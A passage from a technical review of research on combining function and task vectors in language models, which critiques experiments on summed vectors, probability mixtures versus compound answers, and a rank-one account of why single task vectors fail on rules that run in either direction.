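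To explain why addition works, Shi and colleagues also compared the hidden states of individual words in prompts for color, for size and for both. The same word in two kinds of prompt had a similarity of about 0.9, and different words about 0.3. They conclude that the model represents a complex task as a superposition of its parts. But "red" would probably resemble "red" more than it resembles "brown" in almost any two prompts, so the result is weak evidence about how the model represents the tasks. A better control would compare the same word in prompts for unrelated tasks.

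### Which attention heads matter

Finally, Shi and colleagues compared the attention heads through which the composed and direct vectors take effect. They set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how much the model's scores for all possible next tokens changed. They did this with the composed vector, the direct vector and no vector, then ranked the heads by how much injecting each vector changed their influence. Seven heads were in the top ten for both vectors.

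Models of this size have roughly a thousand heads, so two random sets of ten would rarely share one. But the relevant comparison is with a random sum, which the paper doesn't report. The measure counts any movement in the scores, including a general shift towards "yes" and "no", so heads that produce yes/no answers would rank high for any of these vectors.

Li and Li (2026) show how much this can matter in *Uncovering Separable and Composable Skill Mechanisms in Vision-Language Models*, which looks for the heads behind four visual skills, such as counting and judging position. In Qwen2.5-VL, they first took the 20 heads with the largest effect on each skill. On average, interfering with these heads affected some other skill more than the intended one, partly because of answer format. Heads chosen with answers such as "4 people" affected their own skill 40 points more than any other when the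 test used that format, but only 7 points more when the answers were letters. The seven shared heads could therefore mean that the two vectors do the same thing, or only that they call for the same kind of answer.

### Why a conjunction suits addition

Checking whether an object is red and a cube gives the same answer in either order, so this task avoids the ordering problem of chained tasks. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) notes that order also doesn't matter when it sums vectors for several behaviors. Neither check needs the other's result, whereas the second step of a chain needs the result of the first. Success here is therefore weak evidence that addition would work for a chained task like the one that produces "froid".

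However, a sum can also act as "or" rather than "and". Sen Sharma and colleagues added the query states for "find the fruit" and "find the vehicle" in Llama-70B and inserted the sum into a prompt that asked for something else. The list contained one item that was a fruit or a vehicle, and the model favored that item in 334 of 512 cases. They describe the sum as the disjunction "fruit or vehicle".

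The arithmetic of attention allows either meaning. Before normalization, a head scores each item by multiplying its query state $q$ with the item's key $k$, and

$$(q_1 + q_2)\cdot k = q_1 \cdot k + q_2 \cdot k$$

An item that meets both conditions gets the highest total, and one that meets only one gets an intermediate total. If the model has to pick one item from a list that includes a red cube, it picks the red cube, so the sum behaves like "and". If no item meets both conditions, the model picks the best partial match, as with "or". A yes-or-no question has no competing items, so the model needs a threshold that a red cube passes and a red ball fails. If IDEFICS handles its summed vectors in a similar way, a threshold set too low would make it wrongly answer "yes" for red balls and blue cubes. Its overall accuracy of 67% is consistent with such errors.

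## Building a new relation from a weighted sum of known ones

Shi and colleagues could give each vector a weight of 1 because they knew which attributes their tasks combined. For many relations, the components and their weights are not known in advance. For example, "nose" is to "scent" partly as an instrument is to what it measures and partly as a body part is to its purpose, in unknown proportions. Two papers from the University of California, Los Angeles, compute the proportions from the model's predictions on one example of the new relation. Injecting the resulting weighted sum improves accuracy on difficult analogies, but much of the gain comes from training the vectors beforehand.

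### Training the ingredients

Kang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors*, assembled 118 basis relations. Fifteen are simple tasks such as antonyms and capital cities, most of which also appear in the work of Todd and colleagues. Another 79 come from SemEval-2012, a collection of abstract relations such as cause and effect, and the remaining 24 are mainly grammatical. They used GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

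They started from ordinary function vectors and improved them by gradient descent. With the vector $v_z$ for relation $z$ added at layer 12, the model reads a query $x$ such as "rich", and the loss is high if it gives little probability to the answer $y$, "poor":

$$L = -\log P(y \mid x, v_z) + \lambda \lVert v_z \rVert$$

The second term discourages long vectors. Training changes only $v_z$, not the model's weights, so it needs little data. Ten word pairs were enough for each SemEval relation.

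On the simple tasks, these fine-tuned function vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from 54% to 87% in GPT-J and from 66% to 90% in Llama 3.1. The gain was largest in GPT-2, from 17% to 62%. Vectors trained the same way from random starting values did less well, so starting from the extracted vectors helped.

### From one word pair to 118 weights

Consider the analogy "nose : scent :: antenna : ?", whose intended answer is "signal". Kang and colleagues first give the model the word "nose" under each of the 118 vectors and record the probability $p_z$ of "scent". They then compute

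$$x = \mathrm{softmax}(p), \qquad w = Ax + b, \qquad v_C = \sum_z w_z v_z$$

The softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ form an affine map, which they trained on 2,430 analogies made from word pairs of the basis relations. They included the map because some basis relations overlap. For example, three of the datasets contain opposites, and training sets how much each one counts. The weighted sum, $v_C$, is the composite function vector, which they inject while the model completes "antenna :".

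The softmax has an odd consequence if one takes the formula literally. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so no relation can get more than $e \approx 2.72$ times the weight of another. Suppose one vector made "scent" certain and the other 117 ruled it out. The successful relation would then get a weight of

$$\frac{e}{e + 117} \approx 2.3\%$$

and each of the others about 0.8%. Without the affine map, the "weighted" sum would be close to a plain average of all 118 vectors. If the program applies the softmax to log probabilities instead, the weights are proportional to $p_z$ and a few relations can dominate. The paper doesn't say which it does.

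The affine map can magnify small differences between weights, but it also adds something unrelated to the source pair. Written out, the composite vector is

$$v_C = \sum_z b_z v_z + \sum_z (Ax)_z\, v_z$$

and the first sum is the same for every analogy. It could simply be a vector that helps the model complete analogies in general.

### Near analogies, far analogies and SAT questions

Kang and colleagues tested the method on 40 near analogies, whose two pairs come from similar domains (blindness : sight :: deafness : hearing), and 40 far ones (blindness : sight :: poverty : money). They also used 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, and its preparation materials. An answer counted as correct if it was among the model's five most probable. The baseline was the same model given the source pair in its prompt but no vector. The accuracies below are in percent.

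| Model | Near: baseline | Near: composite | Far: baseline | Far: composite | SAT: baseline | SAT: composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 50.0 | 58.5 | 22.5 | 44.5 | 19.8 | 28.6 |
| GPT-J | 75.0 | 78.0 | 42.5 | 61.0 | 33.4 | 49.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 77.5 | 74.5 | 60.0 | 74.5 | 51.9 | 56.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 | 85.0 | 57.5 | 74.0 | 52.7 | 58.8 |

The SAT gains in the table are 8.8 points for GPT-2, 15.7 for GPT-J, 4.4 for Llama 2 and 6.1 for Llama 3.1. The paper's main text gives different gains for two of these models, 12.9 for GPT-2 and 18.6 for GPT-J.

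Far analogies improved in every model by 14.5 to 22 points, which is only six to nine more correct answers out of 40. The SAT set is much larger, but results varied between the five training runs, with a reported spread of about 9 points for both Llama models. The paper labels this figure as both a standard deviation and a standard error. Even if it is a standard deviation, the average would be uncertain by about 4 points, so the SAT gains in the Llama models could be due to chance.

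Performance on near analogies did not change consistently. Kang and colleagues suggest that a model can solve these by association, since "deafness" is already linked to "hearing", and that the vector steers it away from this shortcut. Results on a benchmark of 2,000 mostly near analogies fit this explanation. GPT-2 gained 6 to 10 points on questions about meaning, while Llama 3.1 fell from 87% to 82% on general knowledge and from 96% to 87% on word formation, such as "able" and "unable". Many of the benchmark's relations overlap with the basis, so the method can lower accuracy even when the basis includes the relevant relation.

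Counting the top five answers is reasonable when several words are acceptable, such as "wealth" and "money" for "poverty", but it also favors mixtures of relations. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* reports that weighted averages of two task vectors led Llama 3 8B to assign some probability to both tasks' answers. A composite vector might therefore score well by putting the answers of several relations in the top five, without specifying the new relation.

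### How much the training contributes

Kang and colleagues also tried the method with the original extracted vectors, and without the affine map. Averaged over the four models, the accuracies in percent were:

| Vectors | Affine map | Near | Far | SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.5 | 45.6 | 39.5 |
| Extracted | no | 68.5 | 52.0 | 38.3 |
| Extracted | yes | 68.5 | 54.1 | 40.6 |
| Fine-tuned | no | 69.6 | 60.5 | 45.3 |
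| Fine-tuned | yes | 74.0 | 63.5 | 48.2 |

The second row is the closest test of whether the model's own vectors can be usefully added without fine-tuning or an affine map. The sum gained 6 points on far analogies, lost 4 on near ones and made little difference on the SAT. Fine-tuning the vectors added another 8.5 points on far analogies and 7 on the SAT, and the affine map then added about 3 on each. The full result therefore shows that a useful combination of *trained* vectors exists, which is a weaker claim than that function vectors compose.

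The comparison slightly exaggerates the role of training. SemEval has too few word pairs per relation to extract 79 separate vectors, so Kang and colleagues extracted one for each of ten broad types and fine-tuned each into several. The untrained mixture therefore had at most 49 different vectors, and some of the improvement may come from the trained mixture having more.

How new the relations were is also debatable. Kang and colleagues write that neither the far analogies nor the SAT questions share relations with the training data. Yet the SemEval relations include prevention, as in "antidote : poison", and the far analogies include "aspirin : pain :: muffler : noise" and "immunization : disease :: forewarning : surprise". For such problems, a single basis vector might be enough, as long as the other 117 contributed little to the sum.

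### Above and left in images

Spatial relations make a cleaner test, because "above left" should obviously combine "above" and "left of". *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* uses pictures of six everyday objects scattered on a plain background. The model gets the name of one object and must name the one in a given relation to it. The researchers made vectors for "above", "below", "left of" and "right of", then tested weighted sums of them on 1,000 problems with the four diagonal relations.

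The weights come from one source image and need no training. If $p_t$ is the probability of the correct object under the vector for relation $t$, then

$$w_t = \frac{p_t}{\sum_{s} p_{s}}$$

If the vectors for "above" and "left of" each gave the source object a probability of 0.3 and the other two each gave it 0.1, the weights would be 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125. The weights always sum to 1, so the part that all the vectors share keeps its normal size.

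When only the top answer counted, OpenFlamingo, a 4-billion-parameter model, named the right object 16.8% of the time with the composite vector, compared with 8.1% when prompted with four examples. The newer Qwen3-VL, which is the same size, scored 45.1% with the vector and 28.7% with the examples.

Both scores look weaker when compared with simple baselines. A model that named one of the other five objects at random would score 20%, more than OpenFlamingo did. If the test images for Qwen3-VL have an object in each diagonal direction, as the training images do for the four basic directions, a model that used only "above" would choose between two objects and be right half the time. Qwen3-VL's 45% accuracy doesn't rule this out, and the paper doesn't report how the single vectors did on the diagonals.

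The vectors were probably fine-tuned, though the paper doesn't say so explicitly. On the four basic relations with unfamiliar objects, Qwen3-VL reached 23% with extracted vectors and 72% with vectors fine-tuned on 1,000 images, so a mixture of extracted vectors would be unlikely to reach 45% on harder relations. If the vectors were fine-tuned, comparing them with four-example prompting is uneven, because they were trained on many more examples.

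The choice of weights can hardly have mattered in OpenFlamingo, because the cosine similarities between its four vectors are all at least 0.90. If the vectors are equally long, an even mixture of "above" and "left of" has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with an even mixture of "below" and "right of", although the two should have opposite meanings. The same calculation gives 0.28 for Qwen3-VL, so its mixtures do differ. OpenFlamingo's doubled accuracy may mostly reflect what its vectors share, perhaps an instruction to name some object in the picture.

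Function vectors for different relations are also similar in text models. In Llama 3.1 70B, Opiełka and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.90 between function vectors from the same question format, across seven relations. The average was 0.55 for their "concept vectors", which they built from attention heads whose outputs depend on the relation and not the format. Concept vectors steer the model less strongly, but changing the weights in a weighted sum of them would change the result more.

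### What a blend of relations means

The formula for the image weights is Bayes' rule. If exactly one of the four basic relations holds and all are equally likely beforehand, $w_t$ is the probability that relation $t$ holds, given the source example. Equal weights on "above" and "left of" then mean that the relation is one or the other, not both.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found that small transformers do use mixtures in this way. They trained models on sequences such as rolls of biased dice, where the task is to work out which die is in use. After a few rolls, the hidden state was close to a weighted average of the vectors for the known dice, with each weight close to the Bayesian probability of that die. When the researchers changed the weights, the model's predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture.

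In models trained on many dice, however, information about a die that was not in the training data lay in directions nearly perpendicular to the main task vectors. Erasing those directions removed 96% of what the model gained from context on new dice and 4% of what it gained on the main familiar dice. Yan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in most of 12 pretrained language models when they added an unnatural transformation to a known word task. That evidence is observational, and the models may not have worked out the altered tasks. Still, it suggests that even if a weighted sum makes a model perform a new task, the sum may not resemble the model's own representation of that task.

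A correct answer doesn't prove that the summed vector acts as "and", because many different vectors can have the same effect on a model's output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to the many directions in a hidden state along which small changes leave the output unchanged. In the diagonal images, a vector that means "above or left" might still pick out the right object, just as a sum that acts as "or" can still pick the red cube from a list.

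Comparing the vectors directly avoids this problem. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, made this comparison in the text model Llama 3.2 3B without training any vectors. They averaged the model's hidden states over sentences such as "The cup is above the table", added the averages for "above" and "left", and compared the sum with the average for "diagonally above and left". The mean cosine similarity over the four diagonals was 0.40, and it rose to 0.99 after they reduced the states to the few dimensions that best separate the spatial relations.

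The second figure is less remarkable than it seems, because if "above" and "left" are perpendicular and equally long, any vector between them has a cosine of at least 0.71 with their sum. But 0.99 is well above that, so the spatial part of the hidden state appears to be additive, while the rest does not. Tehenan and colleagues also steered the model with single directions, which succeeded in 446 of 600 trials, but didn't report steering it with a sum.

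A weighted sum can't express a chain of operations. A person's maternal grandmother is their mother's mother, but adding the "mother" vector to itself, with any weights, only rescales that vector.

### Separating the combination from the training

Swapping the source pairs would be a simple check on the word analogies. The weights for "antenna" would then come from "aspirin : pain" instead of "nose : scent", with the vectors and the affine map unchanged. If accuracy on far analogies remained near 60%, the gain would have little to do with identifying the relation. Injecting only the constant part of the composite vector, $\sum_z b_z v_z$, would test the same thing. In both tests, the source pair should not appear in the target prompt, because the model could infer the relation from it.

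One could train a single vector on the same 2,430 analogies and use it for every problem to see what training alone can do. Replacing the 118 relation vectors with random ones and retraining the affine map would show whether the basis vectors need to represent relations. The best-scoring basis vector should also be tested by itself.

One could also extract a direct vector for a new relation and measure how much of it the basis can reproduce, after subtracting the part common to all the vectors. In GPT-J, whose hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, 118 unrelated vectors would account for about 3% of a random vector's squared length. A much larger share would be good evidence that the new relation is made of the known ones.

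For the images, the most useful test is an equal-weight mixture of the extracted vectors for "above" and "left of", with no fine-tuning and no source example. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* suggests that such fixed mixtures might work even better. It gives no results for them because they skip the step of inferring the relation. That step matters for solving analogies, but it isn't needed to test whether adding the two vectors produces the compound relation.

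## When a combined vector gives either answer instead of a combined one

When a model receives the query "91@83=" and the average of two task vectors, one for copying the first number and one for copying the second, it may answer 91 half of the time and 83 the other half. This is a mixture of the two tasks' answers. A compound answer would use both numbers, for example by giving their sum, 174.

Xiong, Cai and colleagues first produced such mixtures with prompts in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, then tried to reproduce them with vectors.

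### Prompts that mix several tasks

They gave GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 72B prompts with 20 examples of each of three or four tasks, in random order, followed by one query. They tested four sets of tasks:

- copying the first of two numbers, copying the second, or adding them
- adding two numbers and giving the result as a numeral or in English, French or Spanish words
- naming a country's capital, naming its continent, or capitalizing its name
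- giving a word's first or last letter, in lower or upper case

For each set of tasks, they ran 100 prompts and computed the probability of every complete correct answer. All three models gave a noticeable median probability to the answers of at least two tasks in every set. For one prompt ending in "91+83", Llama 3 70B gave the four correct answers 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%, leaving 2% for everything else. If the probabilities had matched the proportions of the examples in the prompt, each answer would have received 25%. In this set, Llama favored numerals, Qwen favored English words, and GPT-3.5 had no strong preference, though it strongly favored capitals in the country set.

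On the letter tasks, all three models gave almost no probability to the last letter, in upper or lower case, although half of the examples had it as the answer. A relatively large share of the probability went to answers that fit none of the four tasks. Models read tokens, not letters, so they may have been unable to find the last letter. Or they may have been able to find it, but the first-letter examples led them to favor the first letter. Prompts with only last-letter examples would distinguish between these explanations.

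Xiong and colleagues write that a model can also produce the composition of two tasks this way, such as a sum translated into another language. "Cent soixante-quatorze" (174) combines addition and French, but the prompt contained 20 examples of adding in French, so the model could treat adding in French as one more task in the mixture and didn't have to build it from separate ones.

A mixture is also hard to see in a single output, because once the model has produced the first token of an answer, it tends to continue with the same task. Detecting the mixture requires looking at the output probabilities or sampling many answers.

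Models don't need to be trained on mixed prompts to split their probability between two tasks' answers. Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on prompts that each contained one task, such as returning the second of eight characters or returning the sixth. When a new prompt contained equal numbers of examples of two of these tasks, the model assigned about half of the probability to each answer.

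### Vectors from mixed prompts

The next experiments used Llama 3 8B. For each task, Xiong and colleagues averaged the hidden state at the last equals sign over 100 prompts with 60 examples each. Injecting this average worked best at layer 14 for copying and adding, and at layer 19 for translating numbers into French, German or Italian, so they used those layers. They also extracted vectors from mixed prompts and plotted all the vectors on two axes chosen to separate the tasks.

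When a prompt mixed two tasks, its vector lay roughly on the line between the two single-task vectors, at a position that depended on the proportion of examples from each task. Equal numbers of examples from three tasks put the vector near the middle of all three. But the plot has only two axes and the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, so the mixed vectors may differ from true averages in ways the plot can't show.

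One would expect this pattern if each example contributes its own vector, as Wang and colleagues found for single-task prompts. They also found that the relevant attention heads give more weight to later examples, and to examples that fit only one rule when others in the prompt fit several. So a prompt with equal numbers of examples of each task may not produce a vector exactly halfway between the tasks.

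### Averaging two task vectors

To reproduce the effect without examples, Xiong and colleagues injected a weighted average of two task vectors:

$$v_\lambda = \lambda\, v_{\text{copy first}} + (1-\lambda)\, v_{\text{copy second}}$$

Xiong and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, using 100 queries for each value, and repeated the test with translation into German and Italian. The model assigned probability to both tasks' answers, as it does with a mixed prompt. But the averaged vectors produced more irrelevant answers than mixed prompts did, and the probabilities changed less linearly with $\lambda$. In the translation test, irrelevant answers together received a large share of the probability, though the German and Italian words were usually still the two most probable answers. The researchers conclude that averaging is enough to produce a mixture but doesn't fully explain what happens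 with mixed prompts.

Their category of irrelevant answers would include the sum, 174, so the results don't show how often, if ever, the averaged copying vectors made the model add the numbers. The model could already do this addition task from examples, and counting the sum separately would have made the experiment a direct test of composition.

The plotted probabilities are also averages over queries. If the average for 91-type answers is 50%, the model may split its probability on every query, or it may copy the first number with high probability on half of the queries and the second on the rest. The translation result suggests a split on individual queries, because both words usually ranked at the top together. This difference matters for rules whose direction depends on the input, where each query has only one right answer (see "Rules that a single task vector fails to carry").

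### Averages that produce a third answer

Averaging two task vectors can produce an intermediate answer instead of a mixture of the two tasks' answers. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes small two-layer models trained to infer a number $k$ from examples and add it to a query. Their task vectors lay almost on a straight line, and moving along this line changed $k$ gradually. Given the vector halfway between those for "add 2" and "add 6", such a model should respond to 30 with about 34, while the two tasks would give 32 and 36.

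That isn't a compound answer either, since adding 2 and then 6 gives 38. But if the vectors really lie on a line, so that $v_k = m + k\,u$, a parallelogram sum would produce the chained task:

$$v_2 + v_6 - v_0 = m + 8u = v_8$$

The same two vectors would then give an intermediate answer or a compound one, depending only on the weights. This requires the line to extend as far as 8. When Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-2 a prompt that mixed examples of adding 2 and adding 6, it instead divided its probability between the two separate answers, 32 and 36 in this example.

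### A weighted sum over possible tasks

Xiong and colleagues describe mixtures with an informal model, in which the probability of an output is a weighted sum over the tasks that the prompt might be asking for:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) \approx \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{output} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\; P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

If the two copying tasks have equal weight and no other task has any, a model that performs both perfectly would give 91 and 83 a probability of one half each. It could answer 174 only if adding the numbers were also one of the tasks in the sum.

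The formula does not determine the weights, $P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$. On mixed prompts, they behave more like each task's share of the examples than like the probability that a single task generated the whole prompt. If each prompt has only one task and a 10% error rate, then after 12 examples of one task and 8 of another, the odds in favor of the first are at least $9^4$, or about 6,600 to 1. A model using those odds should answer almost entirely by majority. GPT-2's probabilities instead followed the proportion of examples, even though its training prompts had contained only one task each.

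The simplest assumption is that the weights in an injected vector become the weights in the formula. This roughly fits the small transformers of Yan and colleagues. For one kind of sequence, they set the vector weights by hand, which reduced the gap between the model's predictions and the matching mixture from 0.23 to 0.06, where 0 means identical. When they assigned the weights to the wrong tasks, the gap was still 0.14 to 0.20.

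### Adding or multiplying probabilities

Llama 3 8B's responses to its averaged vectors fit this pattern less neatly, and a different rule may describe them better. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) contrasts two standard ways of combining probability distributions. Adding the probabilities corresponds to picking one distribution at random and drawing an answer from it, which is the mixture described above. Multiplying them favors answers that all the distributions allow.

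There is a reason to expect multiplication from vectors. A transformer computes a score for each token from its last hidden state by a nearly linear step, then exponentiates the scores to get probabilities. Averaging two final states would therefore roughly average the scores, which multiplies the probabilities:

$$P_\lambda(y) \propto P_1(y)^{\lambda}\, P_2(y)^{1-\lambda}$$

Task vectors enter many layers earlier, so this can only be an approximation. As an illustration, suppose each copying vector gives its own answer 98%, the other vector's answer 0.1%, and the remaining 1.9% to the same irrelevant answers. These are the resulting percentages, rounded:

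| Weight $\lambda$ on the first number | Adding: 91 | Adding: 83 | Adding: irrelevant | Multiplying: 91 | Multiplying: 83 | Multiplying: irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 0 | 2 | 98 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 74 | 25 | 2 | 88 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 49 | 2 | 38 | 38 | 23 |

Multiplying makes the response to $\lambda$ less linear and produces more irrelevant answers, because each vector nearly rules out the answer that the other favors. The averaged vectors differed from mixed prompts in these same two ways. A simpler explanation for the irrelevant answers is that the later layers rarely receive a state like the average of two hidden states. The multiplication account predicts more specifically that irrelevant answers should peak near the middle of the range of $\lambda$.

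Experiments with steering vectors, which push a model towards a trait or attitude, support the nonlinear part. For example, in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) used them to make Llama 3.1 8B answer yes-or-no questions as a narcissist would. Within a moderate range, equal increases in the vector's size changed the logarithm of the odds of such an answer by equal amounts, so the probability followed an S-curve. Multiplication would give the same curve for 91 against 83. Bigelow and colleagues mainly tested personas on questions with two possible answers, so their result may not extend to tasks such as translation.

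The multiplication account doesn't explain why mixed prompts gave a more linear response and fewer irrelevant answers than the weighted averages did. If vectors from mixed prompts lie at those averages, they should have the same effect. The later layers may also use the examples in a mixed prompt directly, and a zero-shot prompt has no examples. Injecting a vector taken from a mixed prompt into a zero-shot prompt would test this. If it did no better than the computed average, the difference would have to come from the rest of the mixed prompt.

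### Why some sums might compose

The two copying vectors conflict at the same step, choosing which number to return. Finding an antonym and translating it are different steps, as are selecting and transforming in the list tasks. One hypothesis is that a sum gives a mixture when its vectors favor different results at the same step, and can give a compound answer when they affect different steps. This is somewhat plausible because a large model can divide a chained task between components. *Latent Concept Disentanglement* reports that when Gemma 2 27B names the capital of a city's country, one small group of attention heads identifies the country and deeper heads supply the capital.

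Multiplication suggests another condition, that both vectors must give some shared answer a non-negligible probability. Suppose that for "hot" the antonym vector gives "cold" 90%, "froid" 1% and "chaud" 0.001%, while the French vector gives "chaud" 90%, "froid" 1% and "cold" 0.001%. Adding the probabilities leaves "froid" at 1%. Multiplying them raises it to about 84%, if each vector spreads the rest thinly over thousands of other words. These numbers are invented, but they show how a compound answer could win without the model carrying out two steps in sequence. For 91@83, copying either number doesn't make 174 more likely, so multiplication still gives 91 or 83.

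The two explanations make different predictions about conjunctions. "Red" and "cube" both affect which object to pick from a list, so the explanation by steps predicts a mixture of red objects and cubes, while multiplication predicts the red cube.

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), applying two trait steering vectors at once reduced the expression of the traits by at least 15% with every method tried, and in many cases one trait dominated. A text can usually display two traits together, so avoiding a direct conflict may not be enough to get a combined result.

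A sharper test would use a list of countries, such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", and inject the plain average of the vectors for copying the last country and for naming the first country's capital. If the model mixes whole tasks, it should answer "France" or "Rome", each about half the time. If it mixes selection and transformation separately, it should also answer "Italy" and "Paris", and each of the four answers should appear about 25% of the time. "Paris" is the compound answer, but at 25% it would only show that the parts are separable. The parallelogram sum should then raise "Paris" well above the other three.

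The experiment on many pairs of tasks suggested in "Chaining two transformations of the same word" could also test the explanation by steps, if some of the pairs competed at one step. It should record the probabilities of both separate answers, the compound answer and all other outputs for every query at a range of weights. The explanation would be doubtful if pairs such as antonyms and French gave only "cold" or "chaud" for "hot" at every weight, even though a direct vector for French antonyms produced "froid".

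## Rules that a single task vector fails to carry

A rule for switching the case of letters must turn "a" into "A" and "A" into "a", whereas either number is an acceptable answer when a prompt mixes two copying tasks. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Dong, Jiang and colleagues tested rules that, like case switching, join a task to its inverse, so the model has to tell from the query which direction applies. A single task vector usually failed, even though the researchers had extracted it from examples of the joined task.

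### Joining a task to its inverse

They used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and prompts with ten examples, and injected task vectors as Hendel and colleagues did. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Pair | One way: prompted | One way: vector | Reverse: prompted | Reverse: vector | Joined: prompted | Joined: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, A | 100 | 91 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 55 |
| English, French | 83 | 84 | 82 | 70 | 54 | 35 |
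| English, Italian | 84 | 78 | 82 | 74 | 70 | 47 |
| English, Spanish | 92 | 88 | 89 | 75 | 64 | 43 |
| go, going | 99 | 95 | 100 | 97 | 80 | 41 |
| go, went | 98 | 91 | 99 | 96 | 52 | 33 |
| go, gone | 82 | 82 | 94 | 65 | 55 | 33 |
| dog, dogs | 88 | 78 | 94 | 89 | 76 | 51 |
| Mean | 91 | 86 | 93 | 83 | 69 | 42 |

The gap is clearest for letters, where LLaMA switched between upper and lower case perfectly when given examples but only 55% of the time with the vector. For most other pairs, joining the directions also lowered accuracy with prompting. LLaMA could hardly do the joined French and past-tense tasks even with ten examples, so the vector's failure on those two is less informative. On average, joining the directions lowered accuracy by 23 points with prompting and by 42 points with the vector.

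A score near 50%, which Dong and colleagues describe as random, means that the model knows the pairs but guesses the direction, because a random French word would almost never be right. With the letters, the model produced the right letter in the wrong case. If half of the queries run in each direction and a one-way vector gets every query in the other direction wrong, using only the better one-way vector for each pair would give an average of about 45%. The joined vectors averaged 42%, so they were no improvement.

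The two exceptions were copying letters, where the vector scored 98% compared with 100% for prompting, and antonyms, where it scored 73% compared with 83%. Neither task requires the model to work out a direction. For example, "give the opposite" applies equally to "happy" and "sad".

All of these are direct vectors, so addition can't have caused the failures. Dong and colleagues did not add the two one-way vectors, and a low score from doing so would have shown little about composition.

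### A vector as one averaged example

Their explanation is that an injected task vector acts like a single worked example, formed as a weighted sum of the examples in the original prompt. They derive this for simplified transformers with linear attention, which leaves out the step that turns attention scores into proportions. The examples are pairs of vectors $x_i$ and $y_i$, and the task is to infer the matrix that turns one into the other. Ignoring a scaling factor, one attention layer estimates that matrix and applies it to the query $x$ as follows:

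$$\hat{W} = \sum_i y_i x_i^{T}, \qquad \hat{W}x = \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

The prediction is a sum of the example answers, each weighted by how closely its input matches the query. If the prompt contains only one averaged example, $(\bar{x}, \bar{y})$, the estimate is $\hat{W} = \bar{y}\bar{x}^{T}$. This matrix has rank one, so all its outputs are multiples of $\bar{y}$.

A rank-one matrix can't swap two different nonzero vectors unless they are opposites. Suppose that $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$. Both outputs are multiples of the same vector, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$, and

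$$x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$$

Therefore $c$ is 1 or −1, so $y = x$ or $y = -x$. Dong and colleagues identify the first case with copying and the second with antonyms, the two joined tasks that worked.

They also found signs of this averaging in a pretrained model. The final arrow drew on all the example answers just before the layer where injection worked best. Changing a late example altered the task vector more than changing an early one, as their theory predicts. But a task vector could depend on every example in this way and still contain more than their average. The version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* published at ICLR 2026 describes the vector more loosely, as a representative example distilled from the originals.

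### What this would imply for sums

Dong and colleagues don't discuss adding vectors, so the following is an inference from their model. Let the vector for task $f$ act as the example $(x_f, y_f)$ and the vector for task $g$ as $(x_g, y_g)$. Their sum is then one example with the input $x_f + x_g$ and the output $y_f + y_g$, which gives

$$(y_f + y_g)(x_f + x_g)^{T} = W_f + W_g + y_g x_f^{T} + y_f x_g^{T}$$

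A joined task needs only the first two terms, $W_f + W_g$. A chained task $g(f(x))$ needs the product of the two matrices:

$$W_g W_f = y_g x_g^{T} y_f x_f^{T} = (x_g \cdot y_f)\; y_g x_f^{T}$$

This is a multiple of one of the cross terms. The sum contains what the chain needs, but also three unnecessary terms.

For the letters, write "a" as $(1,0)$ and "A" as $(0,1)$. The matrices for the two directions are

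$$W_{\text{up}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{low}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the matrices, multiplying them and adding the examples behind them give three different results:

$$W_{\text{up}} + W_{\text{low}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{\text{low}}W_{\text{up}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

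The first matrix switches the case correctly. The second is the chain, which capitalizes "a" and then changes it back. The third, which the summed vector would produce, turns both letters into $(1,1)$, an even mixture of "a" and "A". LLaMA made the same kind of error with the direct vector, producing the right letter but not reliably the right case.

French antonyms give a similar result if "hot", "cold" and "froid" are perpendicular vectors of equal length. The examples "hot → cold" and "cold → froid" add up to an example that turns "hot" into equal parts of "cold" and "froid", whereas a direct vector that acts as "hot → froid" would give only "froid". In this model, one vector can carry a chained task, but adding the vectors of its two steps doesn't produce that vector.

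### Why the rank-one argument proves too much

Taken literally, the argument also rules out tasks on which task vectors work well. A rank-one matrix sends every country to a multiple of the same vector, so it can't send France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo if those cities lie in different directions. It can't even copy both "A" and "B" unless their vectors lie on one line. Yet LLaMA scored 98% with the task vector on a copying task that used the whole alphabet, while the proof about swapping covers only a single pair.

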